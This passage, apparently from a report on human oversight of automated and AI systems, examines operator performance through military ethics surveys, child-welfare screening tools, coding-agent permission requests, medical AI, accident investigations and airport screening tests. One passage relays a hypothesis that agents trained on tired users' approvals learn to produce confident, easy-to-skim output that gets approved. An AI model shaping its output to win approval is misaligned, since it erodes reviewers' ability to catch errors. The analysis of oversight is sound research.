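Soldiers may also behave differently at different stages of a tour. Warner and colleagues reply that, across Iraq in 2007, soldiers who had been there longer reported more unethical conduct, so the brigade's conduct should have got worse. This reply is weaker if those soldiers were also answering about their whole tour, because the ones who had been there longest had had more time to do something wrong. The Army also found that unethical behaviour declined in the last four months of a tour, but the second survey took place in roughly the tenth to twelfth month, so it probably overlapped only slightly with that decline.

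The fighting changed too, and may well have been lighter in the months before the second survey. Warner and colleagues point out that soldiers in the second survey had experienced more combat, which should have made their conduct worse. However, they counted combat experiences since the start of the tour, so the totals could have risen even if the later months were quieter. Some totals hardly rose at all. For example, 50 percent of soldiers had come under attack or ambush by the first survey and 51 percent by the second, about seven months later.

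Quieter months could explain part of the fall in misconduct, because combat was its best predictor. Each extra point on a 45-point scale of combat experiences was associated with about 7 percent higher odds of mistreating a non-combatant or their property, so a ten-point difference meant roughly double the odds. But explaining the whole fall in property damage would take an average drop of about 16 points, and the average score in the second survey was only 11.8. This rough calculation suggests that less fighting was not the only cause.

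The hardest problem is that the training taught soldiers which answers their leaders wanted. Leaders presented the results of the earlier surveys, including how few soldiers were willing to report a comrade. Warner and colleagues argue that the need to look good cannot explain the change, because both surveys were equally anonymous and the second came months after the training. Anonymity protects soldiers who fear punishment, but only the second group had discussed the right answers beforehand. If the true rate of property damage had stayed at 13.6 percent, about 57 of the 421 soldiers would have damaged property, and 36 of them would have had to deny it. Some might have denied it without lying, because they had decided the damage was necessary. But the training could also have increased reports of damage, by teaching soldiers to see that damage they once thought normal was unnecessary.

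After the training, 41 percent of soldiers still did not say they would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant, and 27 percent still thought torture should be allowed to save a soldier's life. These answers suggest that soldiers were not just saying what their leaders wanted to hear. The training probably did some good, but the figures likely overstate its effect on conduct. The larger change, the rise in willingness to report, is even less convincing because it concerns what soldiers said they would do, and the researchers did not compare it with the number of reports soldiers actually made.

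It is also unclear which part of the training worked, because everyone got both the film clips and the discussions with leaders. Warner and colleagues credit the discussions rather than the particular clips. That is plausible, since a soldier who hears his own sergeant condemn looting has reason to expect that looters will be punished. If the leaders were what mattered, a hospital that showed its radiologists videos about automation bias without involving their managers might get little benefit.

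### A stronger design

The division took seven weeks to train everyone, so some units had to wait anyway. The general could have chosen the order at random and delayed the last units by another two or three months. Researchers could then have surveyed trained and untrained units on the same day, asking about the same period. Units would still have varied in how far into their tours they were and how much combat they had seen, but the trained and untrained groups would not have differed systematically.

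Researchers could sensibly assign whole companies to training or no training, because soldiers in the same company share leaders and talk to each other. This requires a larger study than assigning soldiers individually. If researchers surveyed 25 soldiers per company, and soldiers within a company resembled one another slightly (an intraclass correlation of 0.05), they would need about 32 companies for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 13.6 to 5 percent. Warner and colleagues surveyed 20 companies after the training. Some ideas would still spread to untrained companies, which would make the training look less effective than it was.

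Random assignment would not stop soldiers from learning the desired answers. Researchers also need evidence from sources other than the people they have trained, such as civilians' complaints, claims for damaged property, or observers on patrol. Each source has gaps. For example, a villager may be too frightened to complain, and a soldier who knows that an observer is present will behave better than usual. But if complaints, claims and soldiers' own reports of misconduct all fell more in the trained companies than in the others, it would be hard to attribute the result to pretence. An office that trains its caseworkers to oversee an AI system could use the same approach. It could train teams in random order, then compare how often their decisions are appealed or corrected, as well as their questionnaire answers.

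Researchers could also ask each soldier to invent a private code and write it on both questionnaires. They could then see how individual soldiers had changed without identifying them, though some soldiers would forget their codes and others would not trust the arrangement.

### Ethical dilemmas in field exercises

Soldiers discuss films in a calm room, but they often have to make ethical decisions when they are frightened or angry. Wilk, Bliese and colleagues (2013), in *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War*, found that aggression was the factor most strongly associated with unethical conduct, with a standardised coefficient of 0.30. Witnessing atrocities (0.14) and fighting (0.13) came next, and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had almost no association of its own (0.04). In 2006, by contrast, soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems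 were twice as likely to hit or kick a non-combatant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. Warner and colleagues also found that PTSD no longer predicted mistreatment once they had controlled for combat and other factors, although only 28 soldiers in their sample had admitted any. These results suggest that treating soldiers for PTSD, though worthwhile for its own sake, would not do much to prevent abuse.

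Thompson and Jetly, who worked for Canada's defence research agency and its military health service, propose putting ethical dilemmas into demanding field exercises. They argue that stress narrows people's attention and makes them rely on habit and emotion, so soldiers should practise making ethical decisions while tired and under pressure. The exercises would supplement classroom teaching and discussions during a deployment.

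The Canadian forces had already tried something similar in Exercise Maple Guardian, a three-week rehearsal for units about to leave for Afghanistan. During a patrol, soldiers might come across a woman being beaten, or hear that members of the Afghan security forces were stealing or committing sexual abuse. The controllers watched whether soldiers responded properly and whether each level of command passed the report on. If something went wrong, they could repeat the incident, introduce another, or stop the exercise and talk to the leaders.

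This method has a clear advantage over a questionnaire for measuring conduct, because the controllers see what people do. They can also see where a response fails. If three levels of command each pass on 80 percent of the reports they receive, only 51 percent reach the top, even though nobody in the chain looks especially negligent. A controller who recorded only the final outcome might blame the soldiers on patrol for the missing reports.

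Soldiers in a training exercise know that it is not real, that somebody is assessing them, and that a comrade they report will not go to prison. Thompson and Jetly acknowledge that soldiers who raise real ethical concerns may face bullying or isolation, and want the training to address this. They also warn that greater moral awareness could leave some soldiers more vulnerable to distress, at least at first.

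Thompson and Jetly give no figures on whether these exercises improved conduct, and later work does not seem to have provided good evidence. In *Training for Heat-of-the-Moment Thinking*, Messervey, Peach and colleagues (2023) cite a 2016 review which found that researchers had assessed military ethics training under combat conditions only once, in Warner's study. They propose adding three techniques to realistic exercises: naming one's emotions, setting goals in advance, and taking another person's perspective. They outline how to test these techniques but do not test them in the article. An undated opinion piece on The Cove, an Australian Army website, calls for more "ethical impulse training" because targeting decisions are getting faster, but this argument is not evidence that the training works.

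An army could test the idea in peacetime. A randomly chosen half of its companies would face ethical incidents in the first week of an exercise, and every company would face the same new incidents in the last week. Controllers who did not know which companies had practised would score the responses. For units that use AI to select targets, one incident could be an AI recommendation to strike a building that the drone's camera shows is full of children. The controllers should also include sound recommendations.

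### What officers say about AI

Kahn and colleagues cite surveys of military personnel by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow (2024) and by Lushenko alone (2025). Some respondents trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI", which Kahn and colleagues took as one reason to expect West Point cadets to resist bad advice from a machine. The cadets did follow wrong advice less often than civilians, but this does not show that the most cautious cadets were the ones who resisted it.

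Suppose a major agrees in a survey that a person should verify every target an AI proposes. Even if she means it, she has stated a view about policy, not predicted what she will do. She might take "verify" to mean spending ten minutes with the original images, while a colleague who gives the same answer takes it to mean a ten-second glance. On a night with 40 targets and a commander waiting, she may have time only for the glance. Her answer also doesn't show whether she can tell a wrong recommendation from a right one.

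In the Army's surveys, far fewer soldiers admitted abuse than expressed harsh views. In 2006, only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, according to Human Rights First's *Statement on U.S. Military Mental Health Report*. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official said that troops with harsh views had not acted on them, and credited their leaders and training. But some soldiers did admit abuse, and the Army would have to compare each soldier's opinions with his reported conduct to know whether those who admitted it also held harsh views.

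With AI, the error may well go the other way, since expressing caution about machines is respectable. The Greek teachers' and European hiring professionals' stated views on AI predicted their behaviour poorly, although sceptics caught more errors in the annotation experiment. An employer can't know in advance which of these groups its own staff will resemble.

Asking operators about recent acts, as the Army did, is more informative than asking for their opinions about AI. An anonymous questionnaire could ask whether they had approved a recommendation in the past month that they believed was wrong, and what they thought would have happened if they had refused. Logs don't record that belief, so the question could help distinguish operators who knowingly deferred to the machine from those who noticed nothing wrong. The questionnaire would work better in a department of 200 than in a team of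 six, where a manager could guess who had written what. It would miss every error that the operators had missed, which an employer can find only by checking their decisions or giving them hidden tests.

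## Operators in real use: work records and accident investigations

If somebody later finds out that the machine was wrong, a work record can reveal errors that the operator never noticed and so couldn't report in a questionnaire. This happened at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline soon after the county introduced its screening tool.

### Screeners who saw the wrong scores

A software fault gave the tool wrong information about some families. For example, some database queries returned zero when the family had a relevant history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores that screeners saw up to December 2017 with the scores they should have seen. Most were the same or close, but some were wrong by enough to change how the software treated the call.

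At the time, the highest scores carried the label "mandatory screen-in", and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a call with that label. Even so, they investigated only 66 percent of these calls. When the label was there only because of the fault, they investigated 57 percent. The allegation may have justified an investigation whatever the score, so these are not necessarily commission errors. But 57 percent is well above the 45 percent average for all calls, so the label may have influenced some decisions.

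Screeners did better when the fault made a score too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. Social workers then visited the families under investigation and opened a case for more than half of those with underscored calls and 15 percent of the others. So at least 30 or so of every 100 underscored calls led to a case, compared with four or five of every 100 other calls. It is much less clear that screeners corrected for scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

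A screener who listened to the caller and read the family's records could have reached the right decision while paying little attention to the score, and without knowing it was wrong. The researchers suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, which implies that they did not discover it. Operators could therefore correct many individual errors without their organisation learning that its system is broken.

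The researchers think it helped that screeners could still look up the original records, which were correct, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. People hired later would not have that experience, and the study can't show how they would have done. It also can't separate the effects of experience and access to the records, because nobody varied them. Deliberately showing screeners false scores for real children would be unethical, so an accidental fault is probably the closest anyone will get to an experiment on this question.

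### Racial gaps and missing answers

A later study of the same hotline, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), compared the screeners' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child the tool rated as high-risk. That policy would have led to investigations for 67.9 percent of Black children and 50.0 percent of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. The screeners investigated 50.2 and 43.1 percent, a gap of 7.1 points.

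*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) calls it ironic that the county introduced the tool to reduce screeners' biases and then relied on screeners to reduce the tool's. But the screeners did not make the county's decisions much more equal than they had been before the tool, when the gap was 7.8 points. The records are better evidence that screeners kept the tool from widening the gap than that screeners and the tool together narrowed it. A smaller gap is also not always fairer, because these percentages do not show which children were in danger.

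The same study shows how easily such figures can change. In their first analysis, Stapleton and colleagues found that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0 percent of children, and screeners using the tool were right for 46.5 percent. The county then sent them corrected data and advised them to exclude different cases. With the new data, the figures were 48.4 percent for the tool and 50.4 percent for the screeners. The researchers no longer claim that either is more accurate. In both analyses, they also measured accuracy against the events the tool was built to predict, which the screeners were not trying to predict.

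A trial in Colorado avoided this problem by using hospital records, which neither the screeners nor the tool had produced. *Better Together?* reports that between November 2020 and March 2022, a county let its screening teams see a risk score for about half of reported families, chosen at random. The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five people heard the whole allegation read aloud before anyone looked at the score, then discussed the case until they agreed.

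When their families' scores were available, children later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. They also did better on an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, but the average difference was small (0.05 standard deviations) and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Several of the index's components became significant only when the researchers limited the analysis to children referred in the first year. The researchers found a larger fall, of 60 percent, in the share of children with the very worst hospital records, but they had not planned that analysis in advance.

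The teams achieved this while investigating about as many families, and no more high-scoring children, than before. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score saved them time searching through a family's history, leaving more time for what had changed at home. A manager who counted only how often the teams followed the score could have concluded that the tool was useless.

### Approving what an AI agent does

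Software developers now leave much larger records. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for a whole piece of work.

Anthropic may be right that many users approve commands by reflex, but the approval rate does not show it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are dangerous. A careful user rejects all ten, along with 20 harmless commands that she would rather do differently. A careless user who rejects 30 requests at random has the same 97 percent approval rate, but will usually let all ten dangerous ones through. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent, and a 97 percent rate could mean that users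 were rejecting too many.

The 39 percent doesn't prove that users are more careful with plans either, since they may reject a plan over design preferences unrelated to safety. It does show that they are willing to say no to the agent, so general deference doesn't explain the 97 percent well.

The approval rate also leaves out every command that users approved in advance. Anthropic reports that about half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without a permission request, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. A user who pre-approves routine commands and studies the rest could have a lower approval rate than one who clicks through everything, because the remaining requests are riskier.

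Judging reviewers requires knowing which requests were dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and replaced one harmless request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. That is not much better than rejecting 3 percent of requests at random, which would catch 3 percent of the dangerous ones.

The testers caught about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the published account does not rule out that people who got through 50 requests were clicking faster from the beginning. The testers were also working on code that was not theirs, so they had less reason to protect it than a developer at work. Anthropic was explaining why it would replace most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing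 that people review badly. Still, even if real users caught three times the testers' overall rate of 13.6 percent, they would miss more than half of such commands.

Experienced users seem to review agents' work differently from new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions. New users let the agent work without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble, which is a change from gate to switch under the causal test for oversight.

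It is unclear whether that makes them better overseers. Across all users, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply technical information or a correction (32 percent), and another 17 percent of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions users missed. People who had a bad experience with the agent may also have quit long before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting users in the experienced group.

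Better records would help. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, and whether they take longer when the agent's work is more complex. They warn that employers could use such data to monitor staff for other purposes, and that people who know about the measure will learn to satisfy it. For example, a developer could leave a request on the screen for 30 seconds without reading it. It is also harder to define what people should review for an agent than for a risk score. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that an agent can reach the right output for the wrong reasons, so users need to check how it worked as well as what it produced.

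### Whether overseeing AI makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who let agents do their work get less practice at it, so they become less able to tell when an agent has done it badly. A developer who has not written a database query for two years may approve one that deletes the wrong records. Beginners could be worse off, because they may never acquire the skill.

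Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could make itself worse. If a developer of AI agents treats users' approval as evidence of success and trains on it, then approvals from tired users will teach the agent to produce whatever tired users approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. This makes reviewing even harder. The mechanism is plausible, but they present it as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

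They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise while a long plan is under way, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust to them. Experienced users interrupt more often, which is some evidence of adaptation. The objection is also hard to dismiss because much of the evidence for lasting harm comes from self-reports and studies of chatbots, and little of it follows the same people's skills over time.

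The best-known direct evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The tool marks suspicious spots on the video. After introducing it, the clinics did some examinations with the tool and some without, depending on the date.

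The researchers looked only at examinations without AI. In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. In the three months after, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the decline, but the study was observational, and something else may have changed over the winter. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for differences they had not measured. One result suggests that such differences existed. With the AI's help, doctors in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, slightly fewer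 than they had found without help before. The doctors may have lost more skill than the tool could make up for, or these patients may have been somewhat different, or the gap may be due to chance, which is quite possible with samples of this size. A comparison with clinics that had no AI in the same months would have helped to explain the decline.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have changed their habits, for instance by waiting for a mark to appear on the screen and searching less actively when none could appear. A habit might be easier to reverse than a lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between assisted and unassisted work, but the Polish doctors were already doing both, and if the decline was real, that arrangement did not prevent it.

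### A tool that doctors stopped using

Some tools influence their operators too little to cause either problem. The TRICORDER trial (2026), led from Imperial College London, tested a stethoscope that records heart sounds and electrical signals and uses AI to look for heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and valve disease. The researchers randomly chose 96 of 205 British general practices to receive it. Over the following year, those practices did not detect significantly more heart failure than the others.

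Patients whom doctors examined with the stethoscope were more than twice as likely to receive a diagnosis of heart failure as comparable patients elsewhere. That figure may overstate the device's effect, because doctors probably used it on people they were already worried about. The comparison between whole practices avoids this problem, but it measures the effect of having the stethoscope rather than using it. After a year, about 70 percent of the practices had stopped using it or used it only occasionally.

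Algorithm aversion is not the only possible explanation. A doctor with ten minutes per patient may not have time to fetch a device, connect it to a phone and copy the result into another system. About two-thirds of the patients the AI flagged for possible heart failure turned out not to have it after further tests, so some doctors may have reasonably decided that using the device was not worth the trouble. A usage log would look the same whether the doctor distrusted the AI, had no time or had forgotten the device was there, so a hospital would have to ask doctors why they didn't use it.

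### Iran Air flight 655

Accident investigators can often reconstruct events second by second. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew thought the airliner was an F-14 fighter coming to attack.

The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combined radar and other data to track aircraft. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recovered the system's recordings, which showed an aircraft climbing inside a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members in the ship's control room reported that it was descending and picking up speed towards them. The captain had only a few minutes to decide, and the aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings.

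Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought stress and "scenario fulfillment" might explain the false reports. Men who expected an attack, and had heard somebody call the aircraft an F-14, may have unconsciously interpreted the data to fit what they expected. Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that algorithm aversion can be as harmful as automation bias. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output.

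That goes further than the official account supports. Aegis displayed data from which a calm person could have worked out that the aircraft was probably civilian, but it did not recommend holding fire. The crew seem to have misread the altitude or read the wrong number, and there is little sign that they saw the correct altitude and disbelieved it. The large screens in the control room did not show altitude, so operators had to find it on a smaller display and compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Later analysts have also pointed out that the system changed the airliner's track number during the incident and gave the old number to a distant military aircraft. Anyone who looked up the old number would have got data about the wrong plane.

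The display and the numbering were design problems, even though every figure in the system was accurate. A clear up or down arrow next to each aircraft might have helped the operator. Teaching him to trust machines more would not have, because he believed he was reporting what the machine showed.

### The Uber test car in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2019), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, the driver had been looking at a mobile phone for much of the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again about one second before it. (Her lawyers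 later said that she was only listening to a television programme on the phone, and was looking at work messages on another device.)

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the history of her movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had built in a one-second delay to prevent the car from braking hard at false alarms. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

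The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. No driver could have responded to an alert in 0.2 seconds, but the driver was supposed to be watching the road without waiting for one.

The NTSB also faulted Uber for assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing its drivers ineffectively, and lacking measures against the complacency that automation encourages. Uber had recently cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointed at its drivers, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Checking even a small sample could have shown them, long before the fatal crash, whether drivers were looking at their phones. The NTSB traced these failings to a poor safety culture, and also criticised Arizona's supervision of testing.

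Boredom explains only part of what happened. The car had been driving itself for just 19 minutes, well short of Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention, and the programme had been playing on the phone since shortly after the trip began. So the driver did not become distracted after a long effort to concentrate. But after months of uneventful trips she may have come to believe that it was safe to look away, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have objected.

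### How long officers looked at targets in Gaza

Sometimes nobody outside an organisation can see its records. In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published an account of Lavender, an Israeli military system that marks people in Gaza as suspected militants. The account drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target early in the war, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The sources also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

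The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said that systems like Lavender were databases that helped analysts combine intelligence, and that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal and military criteria. Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were likely incorrect, citing later reporting in the Washington Post. They think the way the army used Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders had chosen to accept.

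The two accounts could both be true, because the officer described what he did and the military described what its rules required. Officers may have broken the rules, or others may have examined each target before it reached him. Time stamps from the system would show how long each officer spent on a target, and a file for each target would show who else had checked it. The military has published neither. Jovchevski and colleagues rely on the reports of hasty review to argue that analysts misused the system, so their argument needs different evidence if those reports are wrong.

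If the officer's account is right, the check could hardly have corrected the system's mistakes. Confirming that a target is male catches women the system has wrongly marked, but not men it has mistaken for militants. Twenty seconds might be enough to confirm a conclusion other analysts had reached carefully, but even an hour would not be enough if the officer had no independent information.

### The moral crumple zone

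Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, its operator can act like the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the moral and legal blame despite having had only limited control, and this protects the system and the organisation that built it. Elish does not claim that anyone has to plan this. People tend to look for a person who could have acted differently, and the operator is the nearest.

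One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled an aircraft that could still fly. They had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude because of how the airline and the manufacturer had arranged their work.

The Tempe crash also fits Elish's argument in some respects. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver was charged with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The people who chose the one-second delay and the single driver faced no criminal charges. The Vincennes case fits less well because, although Fogarty's report blamed the crew's errors and found no fault with the machine, as Elish would predict,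 the Defense Department disciplined nobody.

The reply to Elish is that operators have duties that a bad system does not cancel. Uber paid the driver to watch the road. She could see it and brake, and nobody had ordered her to look elsewhere. If blaming the company excused her, it would be hard to say what her job had been. Excusing operators would also remove a protection for patients and pedestrians, because some operators prevent harm even under bad management, and they have less reason to try if nobody expects it of them.

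Both sides can be right, because the driver can be responsible for looking away and Uber for failing to supervise its drivers, without either reducing the other's blame. It helps to ask what a conscientious person could have done in the same position, with the same information and time. Blaming the driver for not reacting to the alert would make her a moral crumple zone, since nobody could have reacted to it, but she can be blamed for not watching the road. An analyst with 20 seconds and no access to the evidence could not have done the job properly, though he could have refused to approve targets under those conditions. He had a duty to refuse, but refusing demands much more of a person than watching the road does, and an army that relies on its junior officers to do it has designed its oversight badly.

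### What hindsight and selection do to the evidence

Investigators already know the outcome when they judge what operators did. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew the outcome of an event thought it was more predictable than people who didn't. Readers today know that the aircraft in the Vincennes case was an airliner, so its climbing altitude seems like the decisive clue. The crew had to pick that clue out from other reports, some of them false, during a battle.

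The Vincennes crew also had reason to fear waiting too long. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft had fired two missiles at another American warship in the Gulf, USS Stark, and killed 37 sailors. The Stark had not fired back, and the Navy faulted its captain for failing to defend his ship. If the aircraft approaching the Vincennes had been an F-14 and the captain had held his fire, investigators might have criticised him for ignoring his crew's warnings. A fair reviewer would judge the decision by what the crew could have known at the time. One way is to give experienced officers the same information, without telling them the outcome, and see what they decide.

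The other difficulty is selection. Investigators study crashes and not uneventful trips, so they can't tell how unusual the operator's behaviour was. Suppose that safety drivers look at their phones 30 percent of the time and that doing so doubles the risk of a fatal crash. They will then be looking at their phones in 46 percent of fatal crashes, compared with 30 percent if it made no difference to the risk. Even ten crashes would be too few to distinguish these possibilities. The NTSB could say that distraction mattered in Tempe only because it had physical evidence about how long an attentive driver would have had to react.

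Accident reports also leave out the operators who succeeded. If a safety driver brakes in time, or a radiologist finds a bleed that a tool missed, there is usually nothing to investigate. A collection of accident reports will therefore make operators look worse than they are. It could also mislead readers about which error is more common, because obeying a false alarm may waste only a few minutes and is less likely to be investigated than ignoring a real one, which may lead to the loss of a ship.

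Organisations also influence which evidence becomes public. The US Navy investigated its own ship, the Vincennes, and its public report did not say that the ship had been in Iranian waters when it fired. Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US officer at the time, acknowledged four years later that it had been. Anthropic chose which figures about its users to publish. Allegheny County told researchers about the fault in its tool and gave them the data, which is unusual. A county willing to do that may also train and support its screeners well, so its results may be better than those of agencies whose faults are not publicly known.

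## Testing operators on the job

Planted test cases avoid the main weakness of work records, which usually don't show whether the recommendation an operator approved was right. Airports have used such test cases for decades to test the officers who check X-ray images of luggage.

### False bombs in real luggage

Airports use software called threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1 to 4 percent of bags. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the officer looks at the bag again without it, so the real contents are still inspected. An officer who does not react in time sees a message about the missed item (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

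The false items partly serve as training, because real bombs are so rare that officers would otherwise almost never see one, and people tend to miss what they rarely find. The idea predates airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyses about 1.2 million false items shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. Some officers happen to get easier images than others, so the paper calculates how many items an officer must see before the score is reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation between officers' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. The usual advice is to require at least 0.7 for a rough comparison and 0.8 if the score has consequences for the officer.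 On average, it took 125 false items to reach 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9.

American officers must take remedial training if they fall below a target in a single month, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The European officers saw an average of 345 false items in six months, or about 58 a month. At that rate, a monthly score would have a reliability of only about 0.5. Unless American officers see far more false items, some probably end up in training because the images they saw that month were hard.

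The European test also became less useful as scores rose. A reliability of 0.7 required 93 items in the first half-year but 189 in the last, because most officers were scoring so high that their scores barely differed. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year, but the average officer would still have seen a typical item more than once a year.

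Scores on false items predicted how officers performed in covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to carry prohibited items through security. Officers found the item in 79 percent of these tests. An officer whose score was one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the average officer's odds of finding it, which would raise the detection rate from 79 percent to about 85. But officers caught a larger share of the false items than of the smuggled ones, so an officer who scores 90 percent on the software will probably find fewer than 90 percent of real weapons.

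Some false items are easier to find because they look unnatural. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 officers on 600 such images. In about one image in six, the item lay at an angle that didn't fit its surroundings, and officers found these items more easily. But the effect on overall scores was small. Without this clue, the miss rate at the airport that supplied the images would have been 12.8 percent instead of 11.7.

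### Covert tests at American checkpoints

In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had got past airport officers in 67 of 70 tests. In one, an investigator set off an alarm, and the officers who patted him down missed a fake explosive taped to his back. International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* cites a source who put the failure rate in another round of tests at around 80 percent. The government classifies the results, so both figures come from leaks.

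These results look far worse than the European ones, but the tests may have been much harder. The department's inspector general told the U.S. House of Representatives that the failures in tests completed that September involved technology and procedures as well as human error. If a scanner can't detect a certain explosive, even an alert officer will let it through.

Covert tests also have to be kept secret from the people being tested. GAO's *TSA Covert Testing* (2019) reports that officers did worse when a contractor repeated tests that staff of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had been running at their own airports. The TSA concluded that local staff had trouble keeping their tests secret. At one airport, GAO's auditors later saw the official in charge of testing stand at the checkpoint during the test. At another, an officer said that colleagues often recognised a test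 because the testers always used the same bag. Word spreads quickly, so a separate TSA inspection unit now warns the airport's security director only just before it starts, tests several checkpoints at once and leaves after the first round.

An American officer who fails one covert test must stop doing the tested task until they have retrained. An officer as good as the European average would fail about one test in five, so a single failure is weak evidence that an officer is worse than their colleagues. Retraining may still help, but treating the failure as proof of incompetence would be unfair.

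Test results are also useless if they don't reach anyone who can act on them. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* (2026) reports that after a classified audit of TSA checkpoints, the Department of Homeland Security let only 13 people see a key finding, none of them in the TSA's leadership. Nearly five months after the audit, the TSA had not formally responded.

### Simulators and observed flights

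Airlines test pilots in flight simulators, typically every six to twelve months, on emergencies too dangerous to stage in the air, such as an engine failure at take-off. Simulators can test whether an operator is able to take over from a failing system. But pilots know they are being tested and often know what is coming. In a 2013 experiment, Stephen Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots the same emergencies in the familiar form used in training and in a less predictable form. The pilots responded well to the familiar versions and much less consistently to the less predictable ones.

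Scores can also depend on the assessor. GAO reports that pass rates in the TSA's annual skills assessment dipped in 2010, when the agency's own staff took over from a contractor and marked less flexibly. Officers also complained that they did worse because parts of the assessment made them anxious, and the TSA later allowed practice attempts before the scored one.

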